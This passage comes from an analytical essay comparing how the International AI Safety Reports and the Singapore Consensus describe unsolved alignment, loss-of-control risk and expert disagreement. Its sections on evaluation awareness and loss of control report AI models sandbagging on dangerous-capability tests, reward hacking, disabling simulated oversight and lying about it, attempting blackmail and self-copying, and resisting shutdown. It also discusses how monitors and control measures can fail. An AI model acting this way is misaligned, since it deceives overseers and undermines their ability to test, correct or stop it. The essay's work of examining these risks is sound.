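The 2025 Report called the evidence on goal misspecification in more capable systems "mixed". It said such systems seemed more likely to exploit feedback "at least in some contexts", but also gave evidence to the contrary. The February 2026 Report says early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback, and omits both the qualification about contexts and the contrary evidence. It also says that better abilities could help systems pursue misaligned goals.

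The new sentence changes the emphasis but doesn't reflect new findings on whether the problem gets worse with capability. All three studies cited for it came out before the 2025 Report. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave narrow AI agents flawed rewards in simulated environments and found that more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward while doing worse at the real task. Perez and colleagues (2023) found that larger language models were more inclined to repeat a user's own views back. Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that learn to exploit simple flaws in their training go on to tamper with their own rewards.

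The 2026 Report also illustrates goal misspecification with the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, though this time it describes the experiment accurately.

Evidence on a related problem did change, and two short updates published between the Reports show how. Both are titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* and are by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025). The First Key Update, from October, covered capabilities and risks, and the Second Key Update, from November, covered safeguards and risk management.

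In October, Bengio and colleagues described "preliminary" research in which some models could, under certain circumstances, detect that they were being evaluated and change their behaviour. They knew of a few demonstrations in which models produced outputs that could mislead evaluators, for instance by underperforming. They also cited research that found these abilities too crude to cause harm in deployed systems, and stressed that most of the evidence was theoretical or came from laboratories.

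The February 2026 report took a firmer tone. It said that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests", and included the trend in its executive summary. It cited tests, many from 2025, by both developers and outside evaluators. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models had also become better at "reward hacking", which means finding a shortcut that scores well without doing what the test is meant to measure.

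The November update describes more of the progress, including new ways to detect and correct misleading patterns in human feedback and tools that help human or AI raters find mistakes. Developers had also begun making some agents ask users to confirm a plan before acting. But it was still difficult to specify desired behaviour precisely enough for models to show it reliably across the wide range of real uses.

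The update also describes an experiment in which researchers further trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. Training on a narrow task can evidently change the rest of a model's behaviour. The update concludes that the overall effectiveness of current measures is uncertain, partly because researchers have few shared ways to measure how well safeguards work over time. This makes it hard to say whether alignment became easier or harder during 2025, but it is clearer that developers found it harder to check their models before release.

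### How long AI agents can work alone

The 2026 Report draws on evidence published before December 2025, and some of its statements about what AI cannot do are already dated. In a subsection headed "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible", Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles.

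Researchers measure progress here with a "time horizon", the length of software and reasoning tasks at which an AI system succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time people need to complete it. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best result rose from 18 minutes to more than two hours in the year to October 2025. The 2026 Report gives a lower figure, about half an hour, for programming tasks that agents can complete "reliably". Since agents fail more often on longer tasks, a stricter standard of success gives a shorter length.

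The Report also states that time horizons had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, a trend that would make its own heading out of date. At that rate, the 14 months from October 2025 to December 2026 would bring two doublings, from two hours to eight. Growth had been faster in the most recent year, with nearly three doublings in twelve months, and at that pace the figure would be about 18 hours. In December 2026 the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has at least kept up with the long-run trend.

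Agents did worse on realistic workplace tasks. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best agents completed only 30% of 175 tasks, such as gathering information and sending emails, in a simulated small software firm. On open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. Agents have improved since, but these results show that progress on software tests does not necessarily carry over to other work.

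If "longer tasks" means software tasks of several hours, the claim that agents reliably fail on them is out of date. But the heading appears in a discussion of loss of control, where a system would have to carry out a plan over a long period while people tried to stop it. Time horizons don't measure the ability to do this. An agent with an even chance of completing each stage of a five-stage plan would complete the whole plan about 3% of the time, unless it could notice its mistakes and recover from them. In February, Bengio and colleagues listed difficulty recovering from basic errors among agents' weaknesses, and a high score on separate tasks does not show that an agent has overcome it.

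### The abilities needed for loss of control

The 2026 Report states without qualification in its executive summary that current systems lack the capabilities to pose loss of control risks. Section 2.2.2 gives the reasons. Models had shown relevant behaviours in laboratories, such as disabling simulated oversight and making false statements about it afterwards, but they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. They also could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing identity checks. Some of this evidence was already old, since the chart of replication skills covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both released about a year or more before the Report.

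The claim that models lack dangerous abilities depends on evaluations, but Bengio and colleagues warn in the same summary that such abilities could go undetected before deployment. The warning doesn't refute the claim, because a model would need considerable skill to hide its abilities consistently across many kinds of test. It does mean that a model's poor result on these tests was less reassuring in 2026 than in 2024.

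Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives the system an opportunity to do so. That opportunity depends on how important the systems around the AI are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing might be able to set up new computing resources or copy its own weights elsewhere, while a customer service chatbot could not.

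People can therefore reduce the risk without solving alignment, by limiting where they deploy a system and what they let it do. Section 3.3 describes sandboxing, which restricts how an agent can affect the outside world, as an effective way to limit harm. But a sandboxed agent cannot do work that requires acting directly in the world, which is often the reason for using an agent. According to the report, companies may also come under pressure to cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop.

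Agents can now finish longer tasks than the Report's evidence showed, which weakens one of the grounds for its claim that current systems lack the necessary abilities. But that claim was about abilities in combination, and longer time horizons do not show that any system could combine long-term planning with hacking, self-replication and evading people trying to stop it.

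## What the Singapore Consensus says in its 2025 and 2026 editions

Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus states as directly as the 2026 Report that alignment "in general remains an open scientific problem". Anyone citing the Consensus for that claim has to infer it from requests for research, or from a few factual statements among them.

### How a research agenda describes a gap

The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann et al., 2025) usually explains what a technique is for, names a difficulty and ends with "frontiers for future work". In the entry on scalable oversight, for example, it calls for "more effective AI debate protocols". That wording implies that existing protocols are not effective enough, but it doesn't show how far short they fall or what they would have to achieve for the problem to count as solved.

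The entries also differ in what work remains. Outside auditors need a way to test a company's model without being able to copy it, and ideally without the company learning exactly which tests they run. Tegmark and colleagues write that such infrastructure is known to be possible, so the remaining work is to engineer it and decide how much access each audit needs. They also describe engineering as the main barrier to computer chips that could block unauthorised AI workloads. Corrigibility, which means that a system lets authorised people change its goals or shut it down, is difficult even in theory. Of these research priorities, only corrigibility would support a claim that scientists do not know how to control powerful AI.

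In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), whose staff helped coordinate the writing of both editions, describe the Consensus as a response to growing concern that AI capabilities are outpacing people's ability to evaluate and govern them. They argue that it is "not merely a list of ideas". The Consensus sets an agenda, but it does not measure how far safety research has fallen behind.

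The 2026 edition is easier to quote because most topics now open with short notes headed "Updates", "Advantages" and "Challenges". The "Challenges" notes often contain outright claims, such as that methods for quantifying safety are neither common nor practical for frontier AI. This format can make the second edition sound more pessimistic than the first, even where the views have not changed.

### The three areas of 2025 and the fourth added in 2026

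The 2025 edition begins with risk assessment, which means estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be. Researchers might test a model for dangerous abilities, or run an "uplift study", which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Tegmark and colleagues also want better metrology, the science of measurement, because current assessments are generally not standardised, repeatable or precise.

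The development area covers most of what people usually mean by alignment. It follows a sequence from safety engineering in which developers specify how the system should behave, validate that the specification matches what people need, build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. Suppose a company specifies that its chatbot should give answers that users rate highly. A flattering chatbot could meet this specification and pass verification, but the specification would fail validation because flattery is not what users need.

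Control covers monitoring and intervention once a system exists. Both editions treat the areas as layers of defence, where later layers can catch what earlier ones miss. Supporting this approach doesn't require believing that any particular layer is hopeless.

SCAI called the 2025 text a "living document". That edition gave societal resilience a single paragraph at the end of the control chapter, while the 2026 edition makes it a fourth area with its own chapter. The new chapter covers incident response, infrastructure and institutions for AI agents, and monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, which was previously in the control chapter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) justifies the change on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunction incidents "show that harm prevention efforts alone are insufficient".

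Much of the evidence for this concerns misuse. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, a web page about the second conference, mentions AI-generated sexual content, scams and cyberattacks, and an expected rapid increase in the use of agents. Casper and Mindermann add that models anyone can download are now an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so the remaining defences have to be outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or fixing vulnerable software faster.

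The addition of resilience as a fourth area is therefore weak evidence that alignment has failed. A model that makes a fake nude image on request is doing what its user wants, so making models follow their users' intentions perfectly would not prevent such images. Resilience would also help with misaligned systems, but the case for adding it did not depend on them.

### Claims about risks, tests, goals and guarantees

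Both editions do make some factual claims about the limits of the science. Several are identical or nearly so.

| Subject | 2025 Consensus | 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of risks | The science of building trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks" | Despite progress, it "does not adequately cover some severe risks" |
| Tests | Current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour | The same, and established methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of worst-case risks |
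| Goals | Scientists largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's frontier systems have | The same |
| Guarantees | Current quantitative methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems | The same |
| Loss of control | Current AI capabilities are insufficient for it | The same |

The 2025 statement on coverage is modest, since few fields of engineering could claim to cover every risk fully. The 2026 statement is more serious because it calls the science inadequate for some severe risks. Neither statement names the risks, so neither is a specific claim about alignment.

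The statement about tests is more informative. Testing can show that a model is able to behave harmfully but can't show that it isn't, because a model that passes may still behave harmfully in response to a different request. Tegmark and colleagues illustrate this with the Morse code jailbreak mentioned earlier, which became known only after the model's release. The 2026 edition cites a competition in which entrants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products.

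A test that finds no harmful answers does not prove that a model is safe. If testers send a model 3,000 varied requests and see no harmful answers, they can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 requests of the same kind. A chatbot that answers a million such requests a day could still fail almost 1,000 times daily. The calculation also does not cover requests unlike those in the test, and attackers look for such requests.

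If scientists do not know whether a model has coherent goals, they cannot confirm that it has the right goals, and they have little basis for saying that it has the wrong ones.

The 2025 Singapore Consensus is not entirely consistent about whether AI systems have coherent values. It cites research in which widely used systems appeared to have consistent values, and even to value their own existence above human well-being. But it also says that systems' behaviour is only sometimes consistent with coherent principles, and that tests of an AI's values can give very different results depending on simple details of the experiment. It therefore calls for concrete definitions and measures of goals.

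The 2026 edition drops the claim about self-valuing systems and the separate entry on studying goals. It replaces them with an entry on the "cognitive science" of AI models, which uses psychology-style experiments to study how coherent a model's persona is and whether its good behaviour carries over to new situations. The edition says it is unclear whether this research will mature enough to verify a system's safety.

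The 2025 edition describes formal verification as certain only "given specified assumptions". One proposal is to extract what an AI has learned and rewrite it as ordinary computer code, which is easier to prove things about. Tegmark and colleagues give the example of a physicist who can program a rocket's steering but could not write down how they recognise their own mother. A system rebuilt this way would keep only the skills that someone, or the AI itself, could put into verifiable code. The 2026 edition keeps this line of research but gives it less space.

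### The "fundamentally unsolvable problem"

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus contain the sentence "This is a fundamentally unsolvable problem", which is easy to take out of context. It refers to the fact that people often disagree about how AI systems should behave.

The 2026 Report describes an example, a family divided over euthanasia. Tegmark and colleagues recommend handling such disagreement through procedures people already accept, such as voting. The problem arises with any chatbot whose users disagree, even if the AI is not powerful.

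Disagreement over which rules an AI should follow is a separate problem from whether developers can make a powerful system do as they intend. Developers could build an AI that reliably follows a rule half the population dislikes, or one that breaks a rule everyone supports. The phrase "fundamentally unsolvable" applies to the disagreement over rules, so it is wrong to quote it as an expert verdict on the alignment of superhuman AI.

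In a nearby passage of the 2025 edition that is closer to the technical problem, Tegmark and colleagues call it "fundamentally difficult" to align a system with even a single human, because one person's preferences change over time, depend on context and sometimes conflict. A person may want a cigarette and also want to stop smoking, and it isn't obvious which wish an assistant should serve. The 2026 edition refers to "fundamental limitations" in specifying what either one person or many people want. These statements support the view that part of alignment is hard in principle, but they concern deciding what goal a system should have. A developer who had decided that would still need a way to make the system pursue it.

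### The control of AGI and superintelligence in the 2025 edition

Section 3 of the 2025 edition separates conventional monitoring and intervention from what it calls the "AGI and ASI control problem". Conventional control is already difficult when a system runs on many computers at once, or when it is driving a car and must hand over the wheel before anyone can safely switch it off. In the section on AGI and superintelligence, Tegmark and colleagues consider systems that may "actively and strategically" try to undermine the controls.

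There is still no dependable form of scalable oversight. The main ideas are debate and giving a weaker overseer more computing power, but the Singapore Consensus warns that these "might not scale to superhuman systems". It calls for oversight that still works when the overseers make systematic errors, and for better ways for trusted, weaker systems to monitor stronger, untrusted ones. It also proposes that researchers try to quantify how reliable such arrangements are.

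Tegmark and colleagues also write that it is hard, even in theory, to ensure that an agent has no incentive to interfere when people try to shut it down or change its goals. The coffee-fetching machine described earlier has such an incentive. It is also hard to predict what an agent would do to its own goals if it could modify itself. They call for theory and experiments on these questions, which they group under "corrigibility and agent foundations research".

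The Singapore Consensus also asks for better containment, meaning ways to keep a risky system from escaping and to keep outsiders from stealing it. Containment becomes harder as agents gain access to the internet.

Tegmark and colleagues make the most general argument, which concerns human operators. They cite Ashby's Law, a principle from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In their version, safety can generally be guaranteed only if the controller is at least as complex as the system it controls. A person who thinks slowly and loses concentration may therefore be unable to supervise a much faster and more capable AI, even with help from other AI systems.

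This argument is strongest for detailed supervision. People can stop a complicated factory by cutting its power, although none of them could direct every machine in it. Ashby's Law gives a reason to doubt that people could steer each of a superhuman system's decisions, but it does not by itself show that they could never shut one down. It is harder to know whether they would notice the need in time, and whether the system would have found a way to keep running.

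Both editions also discuss how developers could avoid the problem by not combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, since systems with all three are "the most difficult to align or control". AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very capable at one task but lacks autonomy and generality. A robotic lawnmower acts on its own but can do little else. Both are easy to control. Like sandboxing, limiting systems this way requires no advance in alignment but makes them less useful.

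Together, these entries are good evidence that the writers knew of no complete method for controlling AI far more capable than humans, but they are not evidence that such a method is impossible or that systems available in 2025 could not be controlled.

### Highly capable systems in the 2026 edition

The corresponding part of the 2026 edition, section 3.2, has the less dramatic title "Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems". It no longer includes Ashby's Law or the entries on corrigibility, containment and the limits of human operators. The writers don't explain these omissions, and nothing in the new text suggests that anyone had since solved the problems.

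The companion report on agents now covers shutdown most fully, and treats it as a practical engineering matter. It recommends that developers put stop controls outside the agent's own reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. It also recommends that operators be able to slow, pause or redirect an agent before resorting to ending the task, and to reverse what it has done. These measures are sensible for a company that uses agents today, but they address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. The report explicitly leaves out agents that work exactly as engineered and effectively pursue misaligned goals, so its list of safety principles should not be cited as a solution to alignment.

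Section 3.2 still covers scalable oversight and adds the concern that AI developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI inside their companies, including for safety evaluations. As a result, Casper and Mindermann write, human operators "may struggle to understand and verify the system of oversight itself". The section calls the unverified alignment of the overseeing AI systems a "core research gap".

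If one AI monitor misses a tenth of an agent's harmful actions, and a second misses a tenth of the actions the first one missed, only one harmful action in a hundred gets past both. But if similar training has given the monitors the same blind spots, the second may catch nothing the first missed, and one in ten still gets through. Adding more AI overseers is therefore no substitute for finding out whether they are trustworthy.

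Outsiders also know little about how far this delegation has gone. According to the resilience chapter, even basic measures of automated AI research still need work, including how often AI systems subvert their instructions and whether automated safety research is keeping pace with automated capabilities research. Without such measures, a regulator could not tell whether a company's staff still understand its safety process.

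The 2026 Singapore Consensus is also more cautious about the benefits of scalable oversight. A company that can supervise a stronger AI can also use that ability to build systems that people could not reliably monitor on their own. Progress on scalable oversight could therefore make a given system easier to supervise but still leave people with less control overall. The 2026 edition also warns against "safetywashing", which means presenting research as safety work when it brings no net gain in safety.

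### Control-undermining behaviour and preventable incidents

Casper and Mindermann name three sets of research priorities as critical after the developments of the previous year. Two concern misuse and downloadable models. The third is research on evaluation, alignment and control for AI that resists oversight. Under this heading, they write that abilities and behaviours that undermine control are "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

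The main chapters support the claim about testing with examples. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model often stated that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. People who design evaluations also now regard reward hacking as a leading concern.

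The more alarming behaviours, such as blackmail and a model trying to copy itself out of its developer's systems, occurred in controlled experiments under specific circumstances. The 2026 edition describes them as possible early warnings of a loss of control. It also mentions existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and warns that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

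In apparent contrast, the executive summary also states that "Many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods". The main text, which fewer people will read, is more cautious. According to the chapter on development, established methods, including fine-tuning, monitoring and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), "likely" could have prevented "some" incidents. The conclusion also refers to "some prominent" incidents, and attributes them to market incentives that were too weak to make companies use what researchers already knew.

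The two claims are compatible because they concern different failures. Some commercial image generators produced fake nude pictures of real people because their providers had not installed effective safeguards, although most reputable developers of closed models already refused such requests. Preventing this did not require a scientific breakthrough. Apollo did run its tests, but the results were hard to trust because the model was aware of being tested.

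Some incidents involve both kinds of failure. A developer can know how to correct a behaviour and still release a model that shows it, if its tests miss the problem. The excessive flattery of GPT-4o, described earlier, was a known kind of problem, but OpenAI's pre-release tests did not detect how severe it was, and the company later withdrew the update that caused it.

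## How to read the qualifications and the recorded expert disagreement

An accurate sentence about unsolved alignment can become misleading when someone repeats it without a qualifier such as "reliably" or "frontier". Readers can catch most of these mistakes by asking four questions.

- Which systems does the sentence cover? It may refer to ordinary chatbots, to the most capable models of the day, or to systems that nobody has built.
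- What is missing? The writers may mean that nobody has a method, that nobody has shown a proposed method to work, or that nobody can guarantee the result.
- Whose view is it? Some sentences give the view of "some experts", while others state a finding in the writers' own voice.
- How recent is the evidence? Writing ends before publication, sometimes by months.

The second question causes the most trouble. If a doctor says there is "no reliable cure" for a disease, that could mean there is no drug, a promising drug that is untested in trials, or a drug that helps nearly everyone but isn't guaranteed to work for any one patient. A patient would want to know which the doctor meant.

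Both Reports carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of any particular contributor. A reader can therefore credit an unattributed sentence to the 2025 Report, but not to each of the 96 experts who worked on it.

### Four sentences worked through

The table applies these questions to one sentence from each of the four documents. It leaves out the question of attribution because the writers speak in their own voice in all four sentences.

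| | 2025 Report | 2026 Report | 2025 Consensus | 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that matter | "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs" | Alignment "in general" is an "open scientific problem" | "not possible" to make "strong assurance about frontier system behaviours" | The science "does not adequately cover some severe risks" |
| Systems covered | General-purpose AI | Not specified | Frontier systems | Not specified |
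| What is missing | A reliable method | A general solution | A guarantee, or something close to one | Adequate coverage of certain risks |
| Date | 5 December 2024 | End of November 2025 | Spring 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| Strongest paraphrase it supports | In late 2024, developers had no training method they could rely on to stop general-purpose AI from producing even plainly unsafe outputs | In late 2025, researchers had no general solution to alignment | In spring 2025, nobody could use quantitative verification to give strong assurances about how frontier AI would behave | In mid-2026, the science of building trustworthy AI was inadequate for some severe risks |

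In the sentence from the 2025 Consensus, Song and colleagues are writing only about techniques that try to prove something about a system or estimate its probability of misbehaving. They do not discuss there whether other evidence, such as years of trouble-free use, could justify trusting a system. They add that continued work may produce practical ways to provide such proofs or estimates.

The sentence from the 2026 Consensus is good evidence that the writers thought the science was incomplete. But Casper and Mindermann don't say which systems or risks they mean, so the sentence can't support a specific claim about alignment.

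A headline such as "Experts say AI cannot be aligned" would be misleading. It doesn't specify which systems are meant, says alignment is impossible when the finding is that no method has been found, attributes that finding to experts in general, and omits the date.

### Unsolved, undemonstrated, hard and impossible

In 1850, preventing polio and using a straightedge and compass to draw a square with exactly the same area as a given circle were both unsolved problems. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that the construction is impossible, while Jonas Salk's polio vaccine came into use in 1955. Nobody in 1850 could have worked out whether a problem was solvable just from knowing that it was unsolved.

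People who call alignment unsolved may likewise be making any of four claims.

**No reliable method exists now.** Of the four claims, this one has the most direct support. The 2025 Report makes it about unsafe outputs. The 2026 Report makes the related claim that developers cannot "fully" prevent overtly harmful actions, and it calls alignment in general an open problem. Both editions of the Consensus add that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour.

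**Nobody has shown that a method works on much more capable systems.** The documents support this too, though less directly. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing research directions will suffice as AI improves, and Song and colleagues warn that some forms of oversight might not scale to superhuman systems. Part of the claim is true by definition, since nobody can test a method on a system that does not exist. The important uncertainty is how far results from today's systems apply to later ones, and it affects predictions of danger as well. Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether and how present capabilities and propensities would grow into a risk of losing control.

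The 2025 Singapore Consensus comes closest to saying that alignment is very hard. It calls aligning a system with even one person "fundamentally difficult" and describes theoretical obstacles to building a powerful agent that will always accept being shut down. The International AI Safety Reports make no equally general statement in their sections on loss of control. The 2025 Report calls the evidence mixed on whether the main causes of misalignment will become easier or harder to deal with.

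None of the four documents claims that alignment cannot be solved. The phrase "fundamentally unsolvable" in the Singapore Consensus refers to people's disagreements over how AI should behave.

More evidence that particular safeguards have failed does not show that alignment is impossible. That would take an argument that covers every method anyone might try. Ashby's Law, which Song and colleagues cite, is the closest these documents come to such an argument. In their version, the law limits when people can guarantee that a system is safe, but a system could still behave well without that guarantee.

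### Where the qualifications fall

Most of the hedging in the two Reports is about how likely loss of control is and when it might happen. Both describe the scenarios as hypothetical or hypothesised, attribute the gravest predictions to "some experts", and call the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

The 2025 Report is much blunter about present methods. Its executive summary states that developers "still understand little" about how their models operate and that existing risk assessments are "severely limited", without attributing either statement to a group of experts. These statements stand out because the introduction warns that the Report often does not put forward confident views, as scientific consensus is still forming.

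Statements about methods are qualified mostly by extent, with words such as "reliably", "fully" or "some". Explanations of why methods fail are more tentative and use phrases such as "may" and "early evidence suggests". Neither edition's section on loss of control mentions experts who think reliable alignment methods already exist.

The 2026 Report's most reassuring statement, that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose loss of control risks, is worded as firmly as the sentence about unreliable methods. Quoting either one as settled science while treating the other as mere opinion would be inconsistent.

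The expert disagreement that the Reports record in these sections is mainly about whether people will lose control of AI, so it gives little reason to doubt that current methods have limits. Those limits also don't prove that loss of control is likely, because a system would still need the ability to escape control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so.

### The three positions of 2025

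The executive summary of the 2025 Report records three positions on whether people will lose control of AI "within the next several years". Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the consequences could be severe. Bengio and his co-authors do not say how many experts hold each position, and they cite nobody for any of them.

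The reports explain that the disagreement depends partly on whether AI will acquire the abilities it would need to undermine human control. According to the 2025 Report, if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that AI will develop these abilities within several years. If progress is slower, AI is unlikely to develop them in that time. Two experts who agree about everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they expect different rates of progress. In late 2024, experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

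As oversight and safeguards improve, an AI system needs more skill to get around them, and some advances in AI could themselves strengthen the safeguards. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI will become far more capable and still expect the safeguards to keep up. But Bengio and his co-authors warn that intense competition between companies or countries may leave too little time for safety work.

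Experts also disagree about whether a capable system would use its abilities against people. The evidence that it might do so comes from cases of flawed feedback, wrongly generalised goals, and mathematical models whose assumptions may not hold for real systems.

How bad a loss of control would be is a separate question from how likely it is. Some researchers compare humanity's position to that of species threatened by human control over the environment. Bengio and his co-authors reply that loss of control would not have to be catastrophic, citing computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. An expert could therefore consider some loss of control likely but human extinction very unlikely.

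The best-known people on the worried side signed a short public statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The 2025 Consensus quotes the statement directly after repeating the three positions. But the statement gives no probability. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 2% could sign it in good conscience, so a signature does not show that the signatory considers loss of control likely.

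### The two groups of 2026

The 2026 Report describes only two groups of experts in the summary that opens its section on loss of control. Some find such scenarios implausible, while others consider them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because of their potential severity.

| | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|
| Positions on likelihood | Implausible; likely; modest likelihood but worth attention | Implausible; likely enough to merit attention |
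| Period | The next several years | None given |
| Works cited for the positions | None | Six for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible, four for the view that they are not |
| Present abilities | "Experts agree" that these create no meaningful risk of active loss of control | "Early signs" of relevant abilities, but below the level needed |
| Recent change | "Modest" advances in relevant abilities | More advanced planning and oversight-undermining abilities, which make systems harder to evaluate |

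The list no longer includes the group that considered loss of control likely. Its members may have changed their minds, or the new wording may combine them with the people who saw a modest likelihood. The wording fits both explanations, since an expert who puts the chance at 80% and one who puts it at 2% could both think the risk merits attention.

The missing time period makes the editions even harder to compare. Suppose an expert thinks that loss of control is implausible before 2030 but likely by 2100. She would have belonged with those who found it implausible in the January 2025 edition and with those who think it merits attention in the February 2026 edition, without having changed her mind. The two editions are therefore not evidence that experts have become more or less worried.

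In the main text, Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether more extreme outcomes, as grave as human extinction, are plausible. Those who find them implausible think either that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect and prevent dangerous behaviour. Both views have published defenders, with six works cited for one and four for the other, but these counts don't measure how many experts hold each view.

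The two sceptical arguments have different implications for alignment. The claim that AI will never have the necessary abilities has no end date, so it is bolder than doubting that AI will have them in the next several years. The argument from monitoring could hold even if alignment remains unsolved, as long as monitors catch misbehaving models in time and the models cannot fool them. Evidence that models recognise tests and change their behaviour therefore matters more for this argument than for the first.

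The worried side's reasons appear throughout the rest of the section: relevant abilities are improving, misalignment already occurs in mild forms, and economic pressure may push companies to give AI more access with fewer safeguards. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about capabilities, behaviour and deployment. The 2025 edition listed only the first two as main factors, although it mentioned that context matters.

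The wording on present abilities changed more in tone than in substance. The later edition drops "Experts agree" and states the claim directly, and its phrase "early signs" sounds more ominous than the earlier wording. But the 2025 edition had already reported "rudimentary versions" of several of these abilities, and both editions conclude that existing systems fall short of what loss of control would require.

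The Singapore Consensus changed further. Casper and Mindermann kept the statement that current capabilities are insufficient, but their section on assessing the risk no longer mentions the split among experts. They call such assessment "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". They also report "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon become like invasive species in cyberspace. It helps to ask whose view this is, because "in the scientific community" could mean a handful of researchers or most of them, and "credible" is Casper and Mindermann's own judgement. Someone who read only the 2026 Consensus would learn of the fears but not of the experts who find loss of control implausible.

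### Probability words and the climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. With or without giving a probability, authors can also rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees.

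Neither International AI Safety Report uses such a scale in its executive summary or its section on loss of control. Their introductions don't define "likely" or "implausible", or discuss whether to adopt fixed definitions. So when the 2025 Report records that some experts consider loss of control "likely", those experts don't necessarily put the probability at 66% or more. Bengio and his co-authors were also reporting what some people think, rather than giving a joint assessment as an IPCC author team does when it uses the word.

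For example, on a made-up panel of ten experts, two put the chance of losing control at 0.1%, five at 10% and three at 70%, for an average of 26%. The 2025 wording would sort them into three groups and the 2026 wording into two. If the three most worried experts lowered their estimates to 10%, the average would fall to 8%, a very large change for anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention, but the 2026 wording would stay the same.

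There is also a good case against putting a number on this risk. Climate scientists can check their models against long records of measurements, but nobody has observed a loss of control in the Reports' sense, and experts do not know which combination of abilities would cause one. Bengio and colleagues themselves list a lack of "uncertainty estimation" about future abilities and behaviour among the gaps in the evidence. A single figure could also hide the disagreement it was meant to summarise, as in the example, where nobody on the panel believed 26%.

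That argument is stronger against publishing one official probability than against publishing the range of experts' estimates, provided that everyone answers the same question about a defined event by a defined date. The 2026 Report already includes forecasts of AI capabilities developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and scenarios for 2030 from the OECD. Loss of control is harder to define than a test score, but the Report's own definition would be a starting point.

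The argument hardly applies to confidence ratings. The finding that training methods in late 2024 could not reliably prevent unsafe outputs rests on many successful attacks and would probably receive a high rating. A forecast that people will lose control of AI within several years would receive a low one, as would a forecast that they certainly will not, because the evidence is thin and experts disagree. Low confidence in a prediction does not mean that the event is improbable. Readers who saw the ratings side by side could tell the firm findings from the open questions without weighing every "may" and "some".

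## How the texts were drafted, and whether the claim was contested

Most statements about alignment in these documents have no named author, so the weight they deserve depends on who wrote the documents, who read the drafts and who could object. The public record identifies the writers and reviewers in detail but contains very little about what the reviewers objected to.

### The procedures of February 2024

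The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024) sets out the principles and procedures for the Reports. The Chair, Yoshua Bengio, makes the final decision on each report's scope, writers, and content, including the wording. He appoints the writing group and a group of Senior Advisers. Governments nominate the Expert Advisory Panel, which was originally designed to have one member for each country at the Bletchley summit and one for the United Nations. The Panel meets at least twice for each report, with Bengio presiding, and comments on drafts. A secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute collects the comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

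Under the procedures, Bengio and the secretariat first try to bring Panel members who disagree to agreement, and if that fails, Bengio decides. The Panel then receives a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Any Panel member who thought the phrase "open scientific problem" exaggerated the difficulty of alignment could argue for different words at a meeting. If Bengio decided against them, they could ask for a printed note of their objection, but they could not keep the sentence out.

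When the UK government announced the principles, it said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them. The approval processes differ greatly, though. Governments must agree on every line of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, and the IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies after it finishes a report. Bengio's procedures give governments no vote on the text and don't require anyone to publish reviewers' comments, even though the first principle is that the process should be "open and publicly known".

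This arrangement makes it easier to write bluntly about the state of AI safety, because no government can insist on softer wording. For the same reason, a blunt sentence in these Reports is weaker evidence of what governments accept than a sentence in an IPCC summary is.

### The review of the 2026 Report

Bengio and colleagues describe how the 2026 Report went from draft to final text:

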